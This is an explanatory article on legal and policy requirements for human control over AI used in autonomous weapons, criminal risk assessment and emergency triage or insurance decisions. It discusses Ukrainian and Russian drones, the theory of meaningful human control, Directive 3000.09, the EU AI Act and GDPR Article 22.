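# Mandatory human control over autonomous weapons, criminal sentencing and critical healthcare

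## Machines in targeting, sentencing and critical care

Mandatory human control is a legal or policy requirement that a person make the decision, or be able to intervene, when a machine's output could seriously harm someone. Governments and international bodies accept artificial intelligence in most kinds of work without this requirement, but they single out a few uses, including weapons that can strike without an operator's command, software that informs criminal punishment, and systems that help decide urgent medical care. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, while legislatures, courts and health regulators have made rules for courtrooms and hospitals.

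Much of the debate uses military terms for the human's role in the "loop", the cycle from gathering data to acting on it. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches the machine act and can stop it. If the human is out of the loop, nobody approves or watches the machine's actions once it is running. The human's role can change during a single flight. For example, a pilot may steer a drone by radio for an hour, then lose control of what it hits when jamming cuts the signal.

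A decision-support system is software that recommends a target, a sentence or a treatment to a person who makes the decision, so formally it always has a human in the loop. Courts and hospitals mostly use machines this way. Armed forces use both decision-support systems and weapons that need no further human decision after launch.

### Weapons that search for their targets

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the strike. Ukraine uses the American-designed Hornet against Russian supply routes. It has a two-metre wingspan, carries 4.5 kilograms and costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report. In September 2026, a defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukrainian forces had launched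 more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

A crew launches the drone from a catapult towards enemy territory, and its cameras then supply the data for the strike. Ukrainian long-range drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press explained in *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). In the last phase, software analyses the live video for military equipment. In Hornet videos, shot from above, the drone passes over a road, a red square appears around a truck, and the drone dives.

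The software looks for a target profile, a general description of a kind of target in terms that a sensor can measure, such as a vehicle's shape, its heat or radar signature, or its speed and direction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that whoever activates such a weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

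It is hard to establish how much of this choice the Hornet's software makes. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told France 24 that the drone can select a truck or armoured vehicle with no link to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI in its operation remains unclear. The manufacturer declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

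On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's summary of the *NYT* report (2026), Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody had been steering it because the drones that struck the city had cameras and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting radio signals. Code from the computer also showed what kinds of target the software could recognise. On this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, and the software was to pick out the propane tanks there during the approach. The Insider reported that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and blew up before reaching the tanks.

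The choice of the station was the last human decision in that sequence. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). The finding comes from one side in the war, though New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computer in each.

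Such strikes are still unusual. Most machine vision in the war has only kept drones locked on targets that an operator has already picked, so that they stay on course when jamming cuts the signal near the end of the flight. The range at which this works has grown from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would operate at once within a few years.

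Older autonomous weapons work under tighter limits. Typical ones are defensive guns and interceptors that fire at incoming missiles. According to the ICRC's paper, an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. Militaries also tend to use them where there are no civilians, or to put up barriers that keep civilians out. Landmines are the main exception, since nobody supervises them.

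Whatever the weapon, the people who plan and carry out an attack must follow international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules come up constantly in debates about autonomy:

- **Distinction:** an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting), civilian objects, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
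- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack:** an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must call off an attack that turns out to break the other two rules.

With a rifle or a guided missile, a person can apply these rules to a particular target shortly before firing. With a weapon that picks its own target, the ICRC holds that the commander has to be satisfied before switching it on that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active.

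### Advice to commanders

Military decision-support systems stop at a recommendation, and a person decides whether to order an attack. The systems combine sources such as satellite images, social media posts and mobile phone signals, and give the commander analyses, predictions or proposed courses of action. Some armed forces use computers to estimate how many civilians a planned strike would kill, and the commander weighs that figure with other information. Ukraine uses AI to help plan operations and to process data on Russian missile attacks, as Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*.

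A person in that position may still add very little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other available information casts doubt on it, or to overlook what the machine fails to flag. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC says that the bias is especially pronounced under pressure and stress, and that a commander who attacks based on the output alone is in effect a "human rubber stamp". The term applies equally to a judge who relies only on a risk score or a nurse who relies only on an alert.

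### Scores for judges

The usual machine in criminal courts is a risk assessment tool, which uses statistics to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Many of these tools are much simpler than the software in a drone. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial, has nine inputs, including the defendant's age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, and whether another charge was already pending.

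The PSA's designers searched about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions for facts in the record that were associated with missed court dates and new crimes, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). They then tested the tool on another 500,000 cases from a different mix of places. It predicts three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new crime while on release, and a new violent crime. A high score means that past defendants with similar records missed court or reoffended more often, but it cannot show what a particular defendant will do.

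After police arrest someone and book them into jail, the tool turns the nine facts from administrative records into scores. As the rules provide, a judge or magistrate sees the scores and then decides on release, conditions or detention. In Texas, TechShare's *Public Safety Assessment* software adds the scores to the system that magistrates already use for these hearings, so that the scores are available "at the point of decision". The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* also describes the PSA as a tool to assist judges.

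Judges vary in how they use risk scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found judges citing scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions, as they tried to get through heavy caseloads under public scrutiny.

Sentencing follows the same pattern. The score appears in a report that the judge reads before passing sentence, as with COMPAS, the commercial tool that Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) investigated in *Machine Bias*. The stakes differ because a sentence may run for years, whereas a pretrial ruling lasts until the case ends.

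### Triage and insurance

Emergency departments cannot treat everyone at once, so a triage nurse ranks patients by urgency. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from one (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to five. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts has added software called KATE to its triage. The group started using it at its flagship hospital in February 2023 and has since extended it to five more emergency departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*.

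The nurse examines the patient and enters the findings in the medical record. KATE analyses them with the patient's medical history and alerts the nurse if a different urgency level may fit better. The nurse can then change the level or leave it, which affects how long the patient waits. KATE comes in after a person has looked at the case, whereas a judge may see the risk score before forming any view of the defendant. Other hospital software suggests a diagnosis, a drug or a dose, which a clinician then accepts or ignores.

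Health insurers use automated systems to decide whether to pay for treatment, often without anyone meeting the patient. A doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment in advance. Software compares the request and the patient's records with the insurer's criteria for cover, then either approves the request or recommends refusal. If the treatment is urgent, a refusal can matter as much as a clinical decision, since the patient may have no other way to pay. Laws that require a person in this process usually require a clinician to review a recommended refusal before it becomes final, while approvals can be automatic.

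### Three kinds of rule

A legislature or group of states that wants to limit any of these machines has three main options, and many laws and proposals combine them.

The clearest precedent for banning a machine is the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a sensor or a footstep sets them off with no human decision at that moment. States first tried to make mines safer through agreements in 1980 and 1996 that restricted their use. The 1996 agreement also called for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay live. Most states found these measures insufficient for mines that a person sets off and banned those outright, but anti-vehicle mines remain legal.

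A rule can allow a machine on condition that a person keeps control of it. The ICRC's proposed treaty on autonomous weapons would set this condition for every such weapon it did not ban. Users would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself once it no longer served its military purpose. States have not adopted the proposal. They are negotiating their own draft in an expert group that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), as the draft is called, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, and would require human judgement and control suited to the context.

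A government can also leave the machine in use and impose duties that apply to many products and public services, such as testing, record-keeping and publication of results. These duties concern how well a tool performs over thousands of cases and do not require anyone to approve each output. California takes this approach to pretrial risk tools under a state law, SB 36. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* page publishes validation studies of four tools, including the PSA, as well as aggregated data on their use and recommendations for reducing bias in pretrial decisions.

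## What human control means

The effect of a rule requiring human control over a machine depends on what counts as control. For most such rules to work, control must mean that a person understands the machine and the situation well enough to foresee the result of the machine's action, can still change that result, and is accountable for it afterwards. Much of the debate is about arrangements that meet only some of these conditions.

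Approval by a human in the loop amounts to control only if that person has grounds to refuse. The value of supervision by a human on the loop depends on how fast problems develop. Review after a decision has taken effect can free a defendant whom a court wrongly held before trial, but it cannot give back the weeks in jail or help someone a weapon has killed. Accountability only identifies who must answer for the outcome, and people can be accountable for things they could not have prevented.

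Official statements often conflate these meanings of control. In June 2026 a US defence official told reporters that a human operator "has always been in the loop", then added that responsibility for any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The first claim concerns approval and the second accountability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition describes supervision but sets no deadline for correction, so a correction made after a mistaken strike would satisfy it.

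### How the phrase spread

"Meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a small British non-profit named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons. The group had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in 2012. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a broader proposal that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. This requirement would apply whatever machine was used, whereas a ban has to define the forbidden machine, and manufacturers can design around the definition.

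The group took the idea to diplomats in Geneva that November. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked them what kind of control people should have over an autonomous weapon, and when that control stops being meaningful. Britain had already promised that its weapons would always remain under human control, so the word "meaningful" mattered. Article 36 (2015) urged the British government to accept that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

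Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, divided the idea into predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. At the same round of talks, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without such control. By then campaigners were using "meaningful human control" both to name the duty they wanted and to identify the weapons they wanted to ban.

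As the phrase spread, people often stopped specifying what humans should control. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted that Article 36 had always specified control over individual attacks, while others left this out and could mean control over the weapon, or over its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. A ship's crew may have full control of a gun, in that they can switch it on and off, while nobody decides on any particular shot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend control further, by treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a person who controls only the drone gets involved after the software has selected the target.

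In September 2025, 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion. Australia did not join them. NATO's principles refer instead to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" for several years before philosophers developed a full theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper adapts this account to cases where part of the process is a machine, and proposes two conditions for meaningful human control.

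The tracking condition requires that a system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if a crew sends a drone to attack fuel trucks and a school bus pulls up beside one of them, the crew would have a strong reason not to strike. To meet the condition, the drone must be able to detect the bus and break off its dive. A careful launch by the crew is not enough if the drone cannot tell a bus from a truck.

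The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects; a signature alone is not enough. A drone fails this condition if the only people involved are an engineer who knows exactly how it behaves but regards the army as responsible, and an officer who accepts responsibility but doesn't know how it behaves.

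A person's distance from the action does not by itself determine whether there is human control. Someone who presses the button may lack control because the screen leaves out important facts, while a system that nobody is operating could in principle be under human control. The theory therefore extends beyond weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began to apply it to self-driving cars.

Article 36 asks for more than tracking, since it wants people to reason about the law and morality of each attack. A drone that reliably spared every bus would satisfy tracking but still break that rule. In practice, the two standards are closer than this example suggests. Proportionality depends on the military advantage of a strike, which depends on the wider battle and not only on what a drone's camera can see. Until someone can show that a machine responds to such reasons, a person has to consider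 them.

### Three legal texts

The best-known military rule is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to the 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026 the White House memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline.

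The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Other requirements make this phrase somewhat more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or request more input from an operator. Its display must be easy for trained operators to understand, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them.

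The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and sets out a procedure for approving such weapons. The official who cited it as evidence that a human has always been in the loop therefore claimed more than its text supports.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which leaves out purely military systems, is about "human oversight" of high-risk systems. The maker has to supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things:

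- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 mostly does not require anyone to use these abilities. If a judge could override every risk score but never did, that would not be evidence of a defect in the tool's design. The article has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

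Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on" automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

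The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since an employee could just click "confirm". The EU's data protection authorities tried to close it in their 2018 guidelines. They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The court rejected this argument, which would have left the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender did not know how the score had been calculated.

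In SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by pointing to the person who formally decides, because the test is how far the score determines the result. The judges set no percentage for "strongly", so a lender that departs from the score in one case out of five cannot be sure whether Article 22 applies.

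### Five working conditions

The campaigners, philosophers and lawmakers started from different worries, but five conditions cover most of what they ask for. The first is knowledge of what the system does, where it fails, and something about the case that did not come from the system. Second, the person needs time to use that knowledge before the harm occurs. Third, they need authority to refuse, which means little if they must explain every refusal but never an approval. Fourth, they need the power to change the outcome, which a commander with full authority but no radio link does not have. The fifth is responsibility, which is fair to place on a person only to the extent that they had the other four.

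| Condition | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A display that trained operators readily understand, and feedback on the system's status | Understanding of the system's limits, its output and automation bias | Not in the article; the 2018 guidelines expect a look at all relevant data |
| Time | Limits on how long the weapon engages, but no minimum for human thought | No minimum | No minimum |
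| Authority to refuse | Senior officials can reject a new weapon | The overseer can disregard or override any output | Not in the article; the 2018 guidelines expect it of a reviewer |
| Power to change the outcome | Procedures for switching functions off | Reversal of an output, or a stop button | Human intervention on request, in some cases |
| Responsibility | Commanders and operators must act with care and within the law of war | Left to other articles | On the organisation, not a named person |

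The three texts cover time least well of the five conditions. None sets a minimum for how long a person must have to decide, although the other four conditions achieve little without time to think.

### Four invented cases

In three of the following cases a person formally makes the decision, and in the other a person sets the limits.

Suppose an operator is watching video from several drones. Software draws a box around a vehicle, labels it a military truck and gives the operator six seconds to approve or refuse a strike. The operator has the authority to refuse and the power to stop the strike by refusing. But six seconds is only long enough to check that the picture shows a truck, not to find out who is in it or what is behind the next wall, so approving the strike would not amount to controlling it. Six seconds might be enough if analysts had spent the previous day establishing that this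 particular truck carries ammunition, and the operator only had to confirm that it was the same one. Most of the control would then lie with the analysts, and so should most of the responsibility.

A commander sends a weapon to hunt armoured vehicles along ten kilometres of road for two hours, and cannot recall it. Before launch the commander has time, authority and perhaps good intelligence, but cannot change the outcome afterwards. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two on a spot someone chose, and much more can change in two hours. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether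 the swarm should be allowed to pursue them one by one, or whether the commander would answer for an unlawful strike.

In the second case, whether humans have control depends on how much can change within the limits. Setting limits in advance could count as control if the weapon operates for ten minutes over open sea with only warships in the area. It could not if the weapon operates for two hours over a road that civilians use, unless the weapon can detect the changes that matter and break off the attack. The 2023 directive does not clearly exclude the use over the road, because a weapon that stays within the intended time and area satisfies that provision. The UN drafts also treat limits on area and duration as measures of control.

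A judge finds the words "high risk" in a report, hears both lawyers a week later and passes sentence. The judge has the time, the authority and the power, and answers for the sentence through written reasons and the possibility of an appeal. Knowledge is the doubtful part. A judge who knows what the tool counts and how often it is wrong, and who has read enough of the file to spot a mistaken entry, is in control. One who knows only the label has handed over part of the decision without noticing. The SCHUFA question applies here by analogy: do this judge's sentences follow the score almost every time? No single case can answer that, only a comparison across many. (The GDPR itself does not cover data that authorities process to prosecute or punish crimes, but a companion EU directive has a similar rule on solely automated decisions.)

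A doctor at a health insurer receives 60 recommended refusals every afternoon and signs them together in ten minutes, without opening the files. The doctor has the authority to reject any of them, and the insurer would then pay for the treatment. But with ten seconds for each and the files closed, the doctor doesn't know enough to decide which to reject. This is the worst of the four cases. It is also the easiest to fix, because no enemy is forcing quick decisions and the insurer could hire more doctors. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the software has already made these decisions, and the doctor's signature serves only to assign blame. A patient may be able to appeal, but that helps only if the treatment can wait a month.

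### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Several critics think that words like "meaningful" and "appropriate" are too ambiguous to define a legal duty. Human Rights Watch (2023) listed "appropriate levels of human judgment" among the ambiguities that the Pentagon's revision left unresolved, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic found that neither version made clear what an appropriate level was. According to the article in Just Security, "meaningful human control", the phrase Human Rights Watch prefers, is equally ambiguous. The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left its own standard flexible because the right amount of judgement varies with the setting. A government could endorse either phrase and claim to comply while giving its operators only six seconds per target.

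Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" usually reply that it is shorthand for specific duties, and that the law often uses such shorthand. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and an attack must not cause "excessive" civilian harm. Those words are too general to apply on their own, but courts, manuals and detailed rules have made them more specific over time. The same can happen with "meaningful human control", and partly has. A negotiator who dislikes the word "meaningful" could delete it and keep the limits on time and area, the readable display and the working off-switch. British policy suggests that the label settles little, since one Defence Ministry document requires "appropriate human oversight" and the wider doctrine around it describes the position as "meaningful human control", achieved through involvement that suits the context.

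I find this reply convincing for lenders, courts and hospitals, and much less so for weapons.

A loan applicant can ask a court to decide what "solely" means, as happened in SCHUFA. But no court routinely reviews targeting decisions, and armed forces mostly judge their own compliance, often in secret. A vague word in a weapons treaty may therefore stay vague, which is a reason to write specific duties into the treaty.

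American lawmakers are so far keeping the general wording. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A later administration would find a statute harder to drop than a directive. But neither phrase sets a minimum for what an operator must know or how long they must have to decide.

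## How laws decide which uses are high-risk

A rule on human control has to specify which uses of AI it covers, since governments don't want a person to approve every output of a spam filter. Most laws do this by defining high-risk uses, which carry stricter duties because of the harm they could do to health, safety or rights.

Lawmakers can list high-risk uses, such as scoring defendants or sorting emergency calls. A list is easy to check, but it dates quickly and treats a crude tool and a careful one alike. They can also classify by product type, so that software inside a pacemaker falls under the strict rules for pacemakers. This works only where safety rules already exist, and there are none for sentencing. A third option is to define high-risk uses by their effect on the person, which covers uses that nobody foresaw but leaves room to argue about which effects are "significant". Finally,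 officials can score each system with a questionnaire and impose heavier duties on systems with higher scores. The EU combines a list of uses with a product test, the United States and South Korea combine a list with a test of effect, and Canada uses scores.

### What the EU bans outright

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids certain practices whether or not a person is in control. The practices banned since February 2025 include social scoring, some kinds of manipulation and most live facial recognition by police in public places. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, added a ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

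One ban forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the state should judge people on what they have actually done. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if verifiable facts already link that person to it.

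The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception broadly. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a reoffending score for a young suspect in police detention, because facts already link the suspect to an offence. Nor does it cover a prison's prediction based on criminal record, violence in custody or socio-economic data. But those facts concern a past offence, and the prediction of a future one may still be based solely on profiling. On this reading, the ban mainly protects people the police do not yet suspect of anything.

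### Two routes into the high-risk category

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent check before sale. These laws cover products such as medical devices and lifts. Much diagnostic software is high-risk this way.

The original definition of "safety component" was too loose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, even if it is part of a regulated product.

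The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Working in one of these areas is not enough, because a system must match a specific entry. Four entries matter most for courts and hospitals:

- **Courts, point 8(a):** systems that help a court with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with deciding how that law applies to a particular case. The Commission considers help with either task sufficient.
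- **Reoffending, point 6(d):** systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess "the risk of a natural person offending or re-offending", so long as the ban on pure profiling does not apply. For this purpose the Commission counts criminal courts as law enforcement authorities too.
- **Access to healthcare, point 5(a):** systems with which public authorities decide who qualifies for "essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare services".
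- **Emergencies, point 5(d):** systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

Whether a system matches a listed use depends on its intended purpose, which the Commission judges from the maker's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not exempt a system if the maker's sales material promotes those uses. A general-purpose chatbot can also be high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for everything and does not consistently rule out the listed uses.

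Putting a person in the loop does not change whether a system is high-risk under the Act. The European Commission gives the example of software that flags life-threatening calls waiting in an emergency queue. The software is high-risk even though a human call-taker decides what to do about each alert. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so a maker cannot avoid that status by adding human oversight.

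### The exemption for minor tasks

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 would have made every system on the list high-risk. During negotiations, lawmakers added an exemption, Article 6(3), for systems that do not materially influence a decision. A maker can claim it if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
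- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares material for an assessment that someone else will make.

The European Commission wants authorities to read these conditions narrowly. For example, a system may sort the papers in a visa file into fixed folders, but not label them "useful" or "less useful". It may tidy the wording of a finished decision, but not propose a materially different result. It may gather prior convictions and probation reports into a file for an officer, but its work is no longer preparatory once it recommends an outcome in the case.

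Makers also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. Suppose a court buys software that extracts the facts from a claim, finds similar past cases and suggests text for the judgment. The part that extracts facts might qualify for the exemption by itself, but the Commission would judge the whole package, which is high-risk.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. For scores about defendants, this rule matters more than any of the four conditions, because these scores are meant to evaluate a person's likely behaviour.

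Otherwise the maker decides whether its system meets one of the four conditions. Meeting one is enough, without a separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous. The maker must write down its reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database.

### Changing the list

Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III without a new act of Parliament and Council, but only within the eight existing areas. A new use must pose a risk at least as great as that posed by the uses already listed. The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

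The article lists the factors to weigh. They include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether the system has already caused harm, and whether those affected can realistically opt out. An imbalance of power also counts, for example where one side has more authority or knowledge, or where the other is a child. Another factor is how easily the harm can be reversed, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The system's benefits and the protection that other laws already give weigh against a high-risk classification.

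These factors fit defendants and emergency patients quite well, because a person in custody cannot opt out of a risk assessment and a patient having a stroke cannot go elsewhere for triage.

When the Commission revises the list, it may also consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. However, an individual maker cannot rely on human control to get its system off the list.

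### Why the list leaves out weapons

A weapon that chooses its own targets would rank near the top for risk by the same factors. But Article 2(3) excludes AI from the Act if it serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates it.

The preamble gives two reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The first reason concerns who has the power to legislate and doesn't imply that military AI is safe. The strength of the second depends on how good the international rules are, and states are still negotiating the ones specific to autonomous weapons.

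The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same system to police forces and intelligence agencies, and the police use it for a purpose listed in Annex III, the European Commission would classify it as high-risk. The company would then have to meet the Act's requirements, but the intelligence agency would have no duties as a user.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties apply yet, including the duty to design systems for human oversight. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the product route. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

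The wait may be longer for courts and public hospitals. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to the European Commission. A court that buys a tool for scoring reoffending risk in 2027 could use it for about three years before the Act's high-risk rules applied to it.

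The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, although makers had expected them by 2 February, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The firm says there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission had promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

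### Five systems under the EU test

The steps are easiest to follow through examples. Suppose each system below is new and is sold to a buyer in the EU after all the duties have taken effect.

A reoffending score used in sentencing is high-risk, even if the judge is free to ignore it. It matches point 6(d), and it can't qualify for the exemption because it profiles the defendant. On the Commission's reading, the ban on pure profiling does not apply because the defendant has already been convicted.

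A tool that scores defendants could fall outside the EU's AI Act before the question of high risk arises. The Act only covers software that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that merely follow rules written by people. A points table with fixed weights, like the American Public Safety Assessment, might therefore not qualify as AI, even though a judge could give its score as much weight as one from a neural network.

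If a case-law tool gives a judge a list of judgments that match typed keywords, it is a search engine and falls outside point 8(a). If it reads the facts of the case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply, it is high-risk, and the European Commission would not allow the exemption. Neither version falls under point 8(a) when used in a lawyer's office, because lawyers do not act on behalf of the court.

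An **emergency triage ranker** that analyses patients' symptoms will often be a medical device. If the device rules require an independent check, it is high-risk through the product route, where the Article 6(3) exemption does not exist. If it is not a medical device, it is high-risk under point 5(d). The maker of a tool like KATE, which comments on an urgency level that a nurse has already chosen, might argue that it only improves finished human work. That argument would probably fail even under point 5(d), because evaluating a patient's health from personal data is profiling, which the exemption does not cover.

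The Commission puts hospital appointment schedulers outside point 5(d) because they have nothing to do with life-threatening emergencies. That is plainly right for a tool that fills empty slots in a clinic's calendar. The exclusion is harder to justify if the tool also decides which suspected cancer patients are seen this week and which next month. A tool that judges clinical need might still be high-risk as a medical device, even if it is sold as a scheduler.

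The Act does not apply to an autonomous drone used exclusively for military purposes, however it selects targets (Article 2(3)). If the manufacturer sells an unarmed version to the police, the Act applies, but the drone still has to match an entry in the list to be high-risk. Software that finds a suspect by comparing faces in a crowd with a database is remote biometric identification, which is high-risk or, in many live uses, forbidden. If the drone instead follows a person by their blue jacket, it uses no biometric data and falls outside that entry.

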